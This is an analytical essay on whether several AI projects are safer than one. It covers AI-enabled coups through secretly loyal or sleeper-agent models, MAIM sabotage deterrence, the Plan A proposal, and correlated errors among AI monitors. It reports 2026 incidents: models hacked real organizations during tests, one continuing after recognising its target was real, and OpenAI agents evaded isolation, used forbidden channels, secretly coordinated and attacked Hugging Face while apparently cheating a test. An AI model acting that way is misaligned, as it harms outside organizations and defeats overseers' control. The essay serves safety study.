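Some people favor merging AI projects early because they think a merger is inevitable and want to design it carefully. Forethought doubts that it is inevitable. Rising costs push toward fewer projects, but two can survive if total revenue is more than double the cost of training. The government could also work with several companies under contract, as it does in defense.

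### How AI could make a coup easier

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about a government AI project because AI could remove one of the oldest limits on people in power, their need for other people's cooperation.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing the plan. The chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI systems could replace all but ten of those people, that chance would rise to about 90%. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose their accomplices and soldiers influence one another. But a plot does become much safer for its leader as it needs fewer people.

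Davidson and colleagues think that sufficiently advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. They worry most about the armed forces, where drones and robots might obey one commander without the hesitation of human soldiers. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs. After taking power, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines.

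The AI systems used in a coup may be secretly loyal to the plotter. The head of an AI project could order its AI workforce to give the next model a hidden loyalty to him, and that model could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If an army later bought one of these successors to control its robots, the robots might pass every test and still obey him on the day of the coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agent" models that behave normally until a particular signal appears.

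A plotter could also gain power by having much better AI than anyone else. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of a human-level AI in 2030. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs. They also cite an estimated 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. If so, access to a new model four months before everyone else could be an enormous advantage.

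In one fictional example, the US government merges all frontier AI development in 2030 under a director named Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he has those systems build a secret loyalty to himself into every later model. Outsiders can't detect it because no one else has comparable technology. When the President tries to escalate a conflict abroad, Reeves' robots surround the White House.

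Reeves starts with a reasonable fear and no plan to rule. Davidson and colleagues think most attempts to seize power would begin this way. The merger removes the outsiders who could have checked his models and makes the armed forces depend on a single supplier. With no competitors, the project also has little reason to let anyone else use its best AI.

### How several projects could restore the check

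If AI makes it possible to stage a coup without thousands of people, governments can try to ensure that a coup would need the cooperation of several AI projects. Davidson and colleagues want armed forces to buy their AI from multiple developers, so that a hidden loyalty in one developer's models affects only part of the force. The suppliers also must not all depend on the same AI project. If four robot makers all use one project's AI to design their machines, whoever controls that project could compromise all four.

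Spreading the contracts may not be enough to prevent a coup. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene. If one of four suppliers is disloyal, a quarter of the robots could take the capital unless someone has the authority to send the other three quarters against them.

Rival projects can also inspect one another's models. Finding a hidden loyalty may take as much expertise as hiding one, so an auditor who is years behind is unlikely to succeed. Forethought suggests keeping rivals close enough by requiring the leader to sell them the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts improvements in algorithms as well as chips.

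Davidson and colleagues also want people outside the leading project to be able to use its most powerful AI. But publishing everything would arm terrorists, so they recommend setting the level of access separately for each ability.

| Ability | Who should have access | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Designing weapons | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | The ability is dangerous in itself |
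| Hacking | First the defenders of critical systems, later many others | Defenders can fix flaws before attackers find them |
| AI research | The project's employees and outside auditors | Somebody has to be able to find hidden loyalties |
| Political and strategic advice | Nearly everyone, or at least auditors and all political parties | One side shouldn't have a far better adviser |

The main weakness of these measures is that one head of government could have authority over all the projects. Davidson and colleagues accept that a serious risk remains even with several equally capable companies. They therefore want courts, legislators and opposition parties to have their own access to information and AI.

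If a government merges the projects anyway, they recommend preserving some plurality around the merged one. Several companies could adapt its models and compete to sell them, while Congress, the courts and allied governments supervised the project. These arrangements would help, but Forethought points out that they depend on policy and are easy to abandon. A company that must compete to survive has a stronger reason to keep sharing its products.

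### Human takeover and AI takeover

Having several AI projects guards against a human coup because their leaders want different things. The head of one AI company would gain nothing from a rival's dictatorship and has good reason to expose the plot. If one company's models are secretly loyal to one person, a rival's models are unlikely to share that loyalty by accident, although a hacker could put it there.

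Misalignment differs from a coup because nobody intends it, and rival developers' AIs may have the same flaw as the AIs that audit them. Finnveden, who helped write *AI-Enabled Coups*, also expects that several misaligned AIs would unite against humanity. He can consistently want several projects to protect against coups while doubting that they would prevent an AI takeover.

More projects also mean more chances of misalignment. A single project that used its lead to test carefully might carry less of this risk, though its AI would face no rivals. The case for merging is therefore stronger for people who expect misalignment to be the main danger. Forethought's researchers say they prefer several projects partly because they think an AI takeover is less likely than many others do. They put its probability below 10% and say a much higher risk could change their conclusion.

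The two dangers overlap, however. A commenter on a forum summary of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who attempts a coup with AI would also make it easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotter has to hand over control and can't rely on other people to watch the AI. If the AI then gave power back to the plotter, that would be evidence that alignment had worked. Davidson and colleagues also describe coups that succeed at first, before the AI turns on its owner. Preventing human coups would therefore remove one route to an AI takeover, but an AI that escaped without human help would still be dangerous.

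### Deterrence by sabotage

No court or legislature can stop a country that is about to dominate the others, but its rivals might stop it by sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack because each could destroy the other in return.

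If the United States rushes to build a superintelligence, China has a reason to disrupt the project, because success could let the United States dominate China and losing control of the AI would endanger everyone. If American leaders expect this disruption, they have less reason to rush, and the same is true of Chinese leaders.

Whether sabotage is worthwhile depends on its chance of success and on the retaliation it provokes. Suppose Beijing counts American dominance as a loss of 80 and an AI disaster as a loss of 100, and puts their chances at 60% and 20%. Its expected loss from doing nothing is 68. Sabotage that works 70% of the time reduces that loss by about 48, so Beijing gains by trying it if it expects to lose less than 48 from retaliation. If retaliation means a war in which it would lose 60, its threat of sabotage isn't credible.

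Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think disrupting an AI project is relatively easy, with methods ranging from secretly degrading a training run to bombing a data center. They say Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) already describes the relationship between the AI superpowers. They also oppose an American Manhattan Project for AI, because they don't think rivals would accept it. A merged project would make America's intentions obvious and give a saboteur one main target.

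Having several developers can make sabotage harder. If China disabled one of five leading American companies, the other four could continue, so China would have to attack all five to cause more than a short delay. A merged project would be easier to stop and more likely to provoke an attack.

### What deterrence needs

Nuclear deterrence works partly because each side can see an attack coming, can retaliate afterwards and knows what counts as an attack, but it is not clear that any of these conditions holds for AI.

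| Requirement | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar and satellites can see a launch | A satellite can see a data center but not the research inside |
| A credible threat | Submarines can retaliate after an attack | Sabotage has to succeed before the project finishes |
| A clear threshold | A missile is in the air or it isn't | AI takes over research gradually |

Critics' most concrete objections concern detection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* examines Plan A, a 2026 proposal that also relies on a threat to destroy computing power, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls a version of MAIM in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In the comments below the post, the critic contrasts nuclear warning radars with a panel of experts, notorious for disagreeing, who would have to decide whether a dangerous leap in AI had begun. A country that relies on such a panel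 could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Rivals can partly make up for this with spies inside the labs, but that conflicts with the case for better security. The Chinese-made components that *America's Superintelligence Project* warns about might also let China watch and disrupt American AI. If American labs became impossible to penetrate, China could no longer tell whether a dangerous project was under way, and might have to choose between trusting the United States and bombing a facility.

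The threat is also hard to carry out. If the leader has saved earlier copies of its model, sabotage that ruins a training run might delay it by only weeks. In a five-year race, the other side could try again, but it might not have time if AI research sped up sharply. A missile strike would cause more damage and could start a war between nuclear powers.

Another objection is that a government might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The critic of Plan A points out that if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. Leaders who foresee this may refuse to accept a system that makes their economies so vulnerable.

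The threshold for action may be the hardest part of deterrence to fix with better technology. Hendrycks and his coauthors worry about AI improving itself without human direction, but a company may let AI write most of its code this year, choose some experiments next year and run whole projects the year after. There may be no clear day when a bid for dominance begins. A country could announce a red line, such as a ban on fully automated research, but a rival could keep a few people nominally in charge and deny crossing it.

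Defenders of MAIM can reply that deterrence doesn't need certainty. A government that thinks there is a 30% chance of losing a $100 billion data center may slow down anyway. That is a fair reply if the government is merely ambitious, but one that thinks its rival is about to win may take the risk or try harder to hide its work. MAIM would probably deter an open, unhurried bid for dominance better than a secret, desperate one.

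### Plurality for great powers only

MAIM would preserve plurality among the strongest states, including a balance between Washington and Beijing, while denying dangerous AI to everyone else. Its second part is nonproliferation, in which governments track advanced chips, protect model weights and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors. It also opposes the free release of the most dangerous models.

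Having one AI project in each of two rival states reduces the number of people who could misuse AI, but does little to protect those who live under either government. A president with sole control of American AI could face a balance of power with China but no effective opposition at home. Competition between states does help limit the damage from a coup. Davidson and colleagues note that if coup leaders control only one country, others may be able to stop them from making their rule permanent. Competition helps less against misaligned AI, because the two national systems might cooperate, as the American and Chinese AIs do in the darker ending of *AI 2027*.

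Countries other than America and China have reasons to object to a balance between the two. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that America controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power. It puts expected 2025 spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion for American companies and nearly $100 billion for China. No mid-sized economy can match this alone, so the paper proposes that several build frontier AI together. This would add a third center of power whose members could check one another, though an alliance that had to agree on everything might move slowly.

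Several governments could also share control of a single AI project. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores this idea, and one of its notes tentatively concludes that it is feasible and desirable. Such a project would differ from the merged American project that Forethought's researchers had doubted, because allied governments could veto a member that tried to take over. But there would still be only one developer, so there would be no second model to check the first.

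### How many projects Plan A would allow

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, which introduces "Plan A", a detailed scenario of what the group thinks governments *should* do. In it, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarizes the method as slowing research, making labs more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

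Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Plan A is therefore meant to let the followers catch up. Companies would publish how they train their models, and governments would ban the rapid cycles of AI-driven research that might let one company pull far ahead. Kokotajlo expects these two rules to produce plurality without a separate policy. Under the plan, companies in several countries have comparable AI at the level of top human experts by the mid-2030s, and everyone stops there while researchers work on alignment.

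Sharing all this research would normally leave developers with less time for safety, as Bostrom warned about OpenAI's early openness. Plan A tries to avoid this by stopping the race. It bars everyone from going past the agreed level, so nobody has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would verify that those companies complied. The plan's supporters think this is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that governments can declare and inspect, and because a secret project using smuggled chips would be too small to keep up. They estimate that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion.

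If the deal collapsed, both sides would race again with far more chips than before. Plan A proposes that both sides be able to destroy the data centers built since the deal, so that neither gains by cheating. But destroying chips wouldn't erase what companies had learned during the deal, and many more companies would be near the frontier when the race resumed. The plurality that Plan A creates could therefore be very dangerous if the deal failed.

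The agreement also leaves largely open how governments would settle disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after release, which American regulators consider dangerous. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell until China agrees to a ban that applies to both countries. *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that an agreement should include a procedure for such cases, especially when failure could mean destroying both economies' most valuable machines. One of Plan A's authors replied that the group had considered more structure and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would improve on the present. Without a procedure, though, the plan could preserve many AI companies but leave two leaders to set their limits by phone.

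China may not want the deal. The critic doubts that Chinese leaders will think they are about to lose. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, goes further, arguing that Beijing could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI that it controls. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal, and such deals have the same difficulty, because inspectors can confirm that each side is keeping its promises but can't make the terms attractive.

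Plan A is also less plural for ordinary users than for companies. It bans further advanced open-weight models, so people would have to use AI in data centers that governments can monitor. The critic reports that the plan caps fully private computing power for consumers at 100,000 top-end chips, compared with 100 billion without the plan. A government that could read nearly everyone's conversations with AI would have a powerful tool for suppressing opponents. The author who replied said that the plan would still work without the ban and with much more private use. If so, those changes would be worth making, because people could then keep AI that no government could watch or switch off.

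The plan's largest political gap may be domestic. A reader of the announcement asked why the US government never takes over the AI companies in the scenario, given that it has legal powers such as the Defense Production Act and that voters dislike the industry. The reader doubted that a government convinced of superintelligence's dangers would leave it in private hands. This is close to Aschenbrenner's prediction, and it is a serious challenge to the idea that many independent American companies would remain after a deal with China. The US government might find a single project easier to inspect and make promises about.

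The AI Futures Project puts the chance of its Plan A or something similar happening at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that China's progress depends so heavily on America's that slowing America would also slow China. One early measure would require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and 20% for research. That would slow progress without reducing the number of companies, and would give outsiders more access to existing AI. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a proposal for slowing AI by reallocating computing power, eight days after releasing a forecast titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion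 Will Happen in 2027 After All". If that forecast is right, there would be little time to negotiate a deal with Beijing.

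## Whether systems from different developers fail independently

A hospital that keeps two backup generators in the same basement can lose both in one flood. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one flaw or event makes several supposedly separate systems fail together. AI systems from different developers could fail the same way, and the extra systems would then provide little protection, as in the earlier example of ten systems with one shared flaw.

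Researchers have measured whether models from different companies make the same mistakes on tests. This is easier than measuring whether rival systems would become misaligned together, which no one can yet do directly.

### Agreement beyond chance

Counting how often two models agree is misleading, because good models agree whenever both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA. They subtract the agreement that two independent models of the same accuracy would reach by chance, then divide by the most that any pair could add to it:

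CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more.

Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on about 810 questions and both wrong on about 10. They would pick the same wrong option on about 3 of those 10, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. Now suppose both are wrong on 40 questions and pick the same wrong option on 24 of them. Both are then right on 840 questions, so they agree on 864, or 86.4%. Their score is (86.4 − 81.3) / (100 − 81.3), or about 0.27.

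Raw agreement rose by only five points, but these models fail together four times as often as independent models would. That fourfold increase matters most to anyone using one model to catch the other's mistakes. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, counting only questions that both get wrong. In the example, they do so on 24 of 40 such questions, or 60%, compared with 33% expected by chance. The rate would still be 60% if both models were wrong on only 10 questions and gave the same wrong answer on 6. The measure therefore shows whether models go wrong in the same way, but not how often they fail at the same time.

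### Does similarity rise with capability?

Goel's team collected the answers of 130 models to two sets of hard questions and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, so that companies reusing their own work couldn't inflate the result. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions.

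Kim and colleagues found the same trend in larger sets of answers. When 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions, the average pair chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both missed. On a harder test with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accuracy mattered more. On the first test, being from the same company added about 2 points of agreement, while a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy added about 5.5.

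Mistakes in the tests themselves could explain part of this trend. Suppose 2% of the official answers are wrong. Those answers could account for at most 1 in 20 of the errors made by a model that scores 60%, but up to 2 in 5 of the errors made by a model that scores 95%. Good models would all give the same correct answer to those questions and be marked wrong. Measured similarity would then rise with capability even if the models' real mistakes stayed independent.

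Forecasting avoids this problem because the outcomes eventually become known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. Some correlation is normal, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, but the typical figure for people in a crowd is 0.1 to 0.3.

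*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested newer models as judges that choose the better of two answers. Frontier judges from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini judges. Between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, the correlation was only 0.07. Combining frontier judges from different companies therefore added almost no independence, but pairing one with a less capable open-weight judge added a lot. The experiment didn't identify the cause.

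### How much a second system adds

If the errors of N models have an average correlation of r, statisticians estimate that their combined vote is worth about N / (1 + (N − 1) × r) independent votes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that estimated unknown quantities, so 30 of them were worth about 1.65 independent estimates. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth about 2.2 independent votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. The number of independent votes never exceeds 1/r, however many judges are added. With the frontier judges' correlation of 0.42, even a thousand judges would be worth only about 2.4.

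Several systems can also be used without taking a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So when the best model was wrong, at least one of the other 14 was right about five times out of six.

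The models disagreed often enough to be useful, but majority voting discarded correct answers that only a minority of them gave. An overseer could instead stop and investigate whenever any model disagrees. That would make use of more of the models' correct answers, but it would produce many false alarms, and the overseer would still need a way to find out which answer was right.

The judges' figures may help in choosing a second monitor. Suppose a frontier model monitors other AI systems and misses 10% of dangerous actions. The table shows how many of those actions a second monitor would also miss, assuming that the correlations measured between judges apply to monitoring.

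| Second monitor | Misses alone | Error correlation with the first | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the first | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| Another company's frontier model | 10% | 0.42 | 4.8% |
| A weaker open-weight model | 20% | 0.07 | 2.8% |
| A fully independent model | 10% | 0 | 1% |

The weaker open-weight model is the better choice even though it misses twice as many dangerous actions on its own. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about methods for making AI safe. They compared seven methods against seven ways a method could fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these failures. They therefore argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails under different conditions.

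Another weakness of AI monitors is that they favor models like themselves. When Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of up to 39 others, each gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One version of Alibaba's Qwen marked 71% of a smaller Qwen's answers correct but only 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the Llama model had scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

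Correlated mistakes also limit the freedom that plurality should give ordinary people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 employers, compared with about 0.3% if the rankings had been random and independent. Some of those applicants may have been a poor fit for the job, but having 20 employers to apply to helped the others much less than it seemed to.

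### Why rivals make the same mistakes

Developers train on much of the same public text, so an error that is common on the internet can end up in all of their models. They also use similar methods. Most train a model to predict text and then tune it on people's or other models' ratings of its answers. Goel's team found that even an unusual network design, Mamba, may not make models much more diverse.

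Models can also learn mistakes from one another. American lawmakers suspect that Chinese models were distilled from other models, which would pass on flaws along with abilities. Links between models aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

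*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) concludes that different company names are weak evidence that systems fail independently. It cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut failures by about two thirds, and another in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their failures were independent.

Models with different ancestors may also make the same errors. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that shared errors exceeded the level expected if errors were independent by 10.3 points for pairs of models with the same pre-training lineage and by 11.6 points for pairs without it. The study of estimates by small models also found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Kim and colleagues, however, found that a shared architecture increased agreement, so the evidence conflicts. Belonging to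 the same family may add little because the influences common to the whole industry are so strong.

A shared supplier can make systems from different developers fail at the same time, and no question-and-answer test would reveal this risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes a technological monoculture, in which many organizations depend on one component, from an algorithmic one, in which they rely on the same decision rule. Its examples of the first are recent disruptions involving Amazon's cloud service and the security company CrowdStrike. Even two models with completely different errors would both stop working if they ran in the same data center and it failed.

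### One testing company and three developers

In 2026, three AI developers had a common-cause failure that came from a shared supplier. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that their models had broken into real organizations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that all three had used the same outside testing company, Irregular.

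Developers turn off many of a model's safeguards for such tests to learn what it can do without them. The model is supposed to attack imaginary targets inside a closed network. Irregular had mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet, and in one scenario it gave the imaginary company a name that matched a real website. A few models targeted the real website.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a separate attack, and found six that had reached three organizations, the earliest in April. None of the victims Anthropic contacted had noticed the activity. Anthropic told Irregular and the organizations on July 27 and published its findings three days later. A news site first reported Meta's case, which Meta then confirmed to Fortune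 (2026).

This sequence is some evidence *for* plurality. A competitor's admission of a problem of its own led Anthropic to find one that had gone unnoticed for months. If there had been only one developer, no rival's disclosure would have prompted it to look.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* argues that the disclosures all concern the same underlying issue rather than separate incidents. Irregular has an interest in presenting them as a single mistake. It also traces the issue to one scenario, whereas Anthropic describes three incidents in three scenarios. The Record noted that Irregular hadn't said how many incidents there were. Still, Irregular's account shows why counting developers would exaggerate the evidence. Models from three companies misbehaved in tests run by one company because of one kind of mistake, which is closer to one observation than to three.

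The incidents are also weak evidence about whether the models share a flaw. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so the models had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise. A human expert with the same false information might have made the same mistake, at least at first. Irregular adds that the real website had poor security and that most frontier models could easily have broken into it.

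Models from a single developer didn't all behave alike, either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real and continued. Claude Mythos 5 suspected the same but convinced itself otherwise. A newer internal model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns that these weren't controlled comparisons, but they suggest that models from one company can differ in ways that matter for safety.

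Using different testers would have limited the damage from Irregular's mistake, but it would not have prevented every incident. OpenAI also disclosed an incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access to make the tests realistic.

The companies may also come to depend on the same investigator. METR investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out, and Anthropic was discussing a review of its own incidents with METR. Using a few trusted reviewers makes results easier to compare, but problems that METR tends to miss would then go unnoticed at both companies.

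### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face differs because OpenAI's own agents worked together. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The main participant was an internal research model.

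According to Fortune, the models were trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Before the attack, they had used an internal messaging board to help one another with tasks, without the company's knowledge.

The incident is good evidence that AI agents from one developer can coordinate without permission. These agents were also working on the same kind of test and had a common interest in a high score, so the incident doesn't settle whether agents from rival companies would cooperate as readily, which Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to do.

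*"Redundant" AI alignment*, a blog post that models many AIs restraining one, leaves out the possibility that several rogue AIs hide their intentions and then work together. Under the post's own formula, even a little cooperation among rogues could matter a great deal. With ten equally capable AIs and the post's middle guesses, nine can barely stop a single rogue. If two go rogue and pool their strength in the same way, they have about 1.4 times the strength of one AI, while the other eight together have only about 1.04 times, too little to stop them.

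### From shared mistakes to shared goals

Test errors are only indirect evidence about whether separate AIs would pursue the same harmful goals, which is the concern in misalignment. Two models can make the same mistake about Colombian law but have completely different goals, while models that make unrelated factual mistakes might both have learned to cheat for high scores because their developers rewarded high scores.

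Test errors are worth taking seriously because they probably have the same causes as harmful motives. If similar data and training make models wrong about the same facts, they may also give the models similar motives. But this is a guess about mechanisms, since Goel and colleagues say that the reasons for the growing similarity still need research. The measured correlations therefore shouldn't be used to calculate the chance that every AI turns against people, though they do make it unreasonable to assume that this chance is tiny just because there are many developers.

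A direct test would give models from several developers the same opportunities to misbehave, such as a chance to cheat or hide a mistake, and record whether they misbehave in the same situations. This would measure shared misbehavior rather than shared gaps in knowledge. It would still miss a model that behaves well only while people are watching.

### What would count as real diversity

Neither company names nor model families reliably predict whether two systems fail independently. A buyer who wants independence has to measure how often the systems fail on the same cases, using tests that resemble the intended use. Kim and colleagues point out that this takes little extra work because existing leaderboards already test many models on the same questions. They urge the organizations that run leaderboards to track correlations between models' errors routinely.

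The testing companies, data centers and reviewers that the models depend on also have to be diverse. Some checks shouldn't use AI, because, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* observes, every model in a mixed group is still a learned system, exposed to the same tricks. Physically removing a network connection is a safeguard that doesn't share any model's blind spots. After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor.

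Using varied systems has costs, and some scholars doubt that uniformity is as bad as critics claim. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) examines the case for using different algorithms in areas such as hiring and lending. It accepts that variety provides more information, but only if the single algorithm is no better than each of the varied ones, and in practice it may be better. In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, employers did best when they all used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection of models but also more alike. An accurate model is worth having for everyday decisions even if everyone uses it, but independence matters more when the second system is there to prevent a rare catastrophe if the first one fails.

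Davidson and colleagues recommend that armed forces buy AI from several developers that don't all depend on the same AI project, which is close to a diversity requirement. A community can also enforce diversity informally. In Buterin's example, Ethereum's members deliberately reduced the share of their most popular program. A regulator could go further and require a bank or power company to show that its main system and its backup rarely fail together. Developers might respond by making their models differ only on the official test, so the regulator would have to keep changing the questions.

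After the 2026 incidents, Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations in a letter about Meta's case. Containment and disclosure rules would have helped in these cases. A testing standard could improve the weakest testers' work, but if every company had to run the same tests, they could all miss the same danger. Congress could reduce that risk by setting minimum standards and letting testers design additional tests of their own.

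## Whether plurality lasts: the leading AI developers from 2023 to 2026

Having several AI systems is a safeguard only if none of them pulls far ahead of the rest. Buterin explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why he doubts that rival superintelligences would stay balanced. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, an AI that is slightly ahead pulls further ahead. The worst case is a sudden jump, where whoever first finds a breakthrough, such as a hundredfold gain in computing power, uses it to find the next ones before anyone else can.

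### How a small lead grows or shrinks

Buterin's argument fits in one equation. Let x be an AI system's capability, and suppose it improves at the rate

dx/dt = x^a

The exponent a sets how much a system's capability speeds up its own improvement. If one system is twice as capable as another, it improves twice as fast when a is 1, about 1.4 times as fast when a is 0.5, and about 2.8 times as fast when a is 1.5. Suppose a leader starts with a capability of 1.1 and a follower with 1.

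| Exponent a | Type of growth | What happens to the 10% lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | Falls below 2% by time 10 |
| 1 | Exponential | Stays at 10% |
| 1.5 | Faster than exponential | The leader is 1.5 times as capable at time 1.5, 3.5 times at time 1.8 and about 200 times at time 1.9 |

In the last case, the leader's curve goes to infinity at about time 1.91 and the follower's at time 2. In practice, some limit, such as the supply of chips or energy, would slow growth before either curve got there, but the leader might be far ahead by then.

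In all three cases the follower travels the same path as the leader, about 0.1 units of time later. The exponent barely affects this delay, but it does affect how much the leader gains during it.

Bostrom also disagrees with Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein about how the shape of growth affects a lead. In his example, a project has a six-month lead. Its AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival's AI mostly improves itself. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein measure leads only in time, so the shape of growth makes no difference in their basic model. They concede that it would matter if the outcome of a conflict depended on how capable each side was, which seems more realistic.

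### What copying adds

The equation assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, but real followers read published papers, hire the leader's staff and train on its models' outputs. To account for this learning, suppose the follower also gains, per unit of time, an amount equal to its gap with the leader.

If growth is exponential, copying gradually eliminates the lead. If the exponent is 1.5, the lead shrinks from 10% to about 7% while the follower's capability roughly quadruples, but the lead then grows again. This happens because self-improvement keeps speeding up while copying closes the same fraction of the gap in each unit of time. In that case, diffusion can preserve plurality only if copying speeds up too.

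Buterin worries that diffusion will slow down. He thinks the clumsiness of large organizations and the leaking of knowledge have kept economies of scale from producing a few giant winners, and that advanced AI could weaken both limits. An empire has to trust generals and tax collectors who may have their own plans, whereas an AI company could put copies of one model in charge of every department. Leaks would also become rarer if AI did most of the research, because few people would know the important secrets, rivals would have no human researchers to hire away, and a foreign agency couldn't place a human spy on a team of AIs. Buterin's proposal for mandated diffusion would have to counteract both effects.

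Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. If AI makes growth faster than exponential, the largest economy could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Trade makes this harder, because smaller countries that trade with one another grow like one big economy. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States has about a quarter, but it could reach about 70% if AI did for it what the Industrial Revolution did for Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold.

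Forethought finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made it much easier for others to build similar systems, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart. American companies would also compete to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A government that wanted to dominate would have to stop those sales and accept lower output at home. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a concerted effort to stop the technology from spreading.

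This gives plurality among companies further value, because a single American AI company could withhold its technology more easily than several competing ones could. Forethought also considers whether one company could outgrow everyone else. It might automate AI research first and then buy most of the world's computing power, but it would still need factories and machines, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of those. A company that started with $1 trillion and kept its AI monopoly for nine months would have to double its physical capital every month to catch up. Forethought calls this unlikely because it had estimated a doubling time of about a year soon after AI matches humans, though a later note says the scenario is more plausible if AI research speeds up sharply first.

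### Whether AI research already feeds on itself

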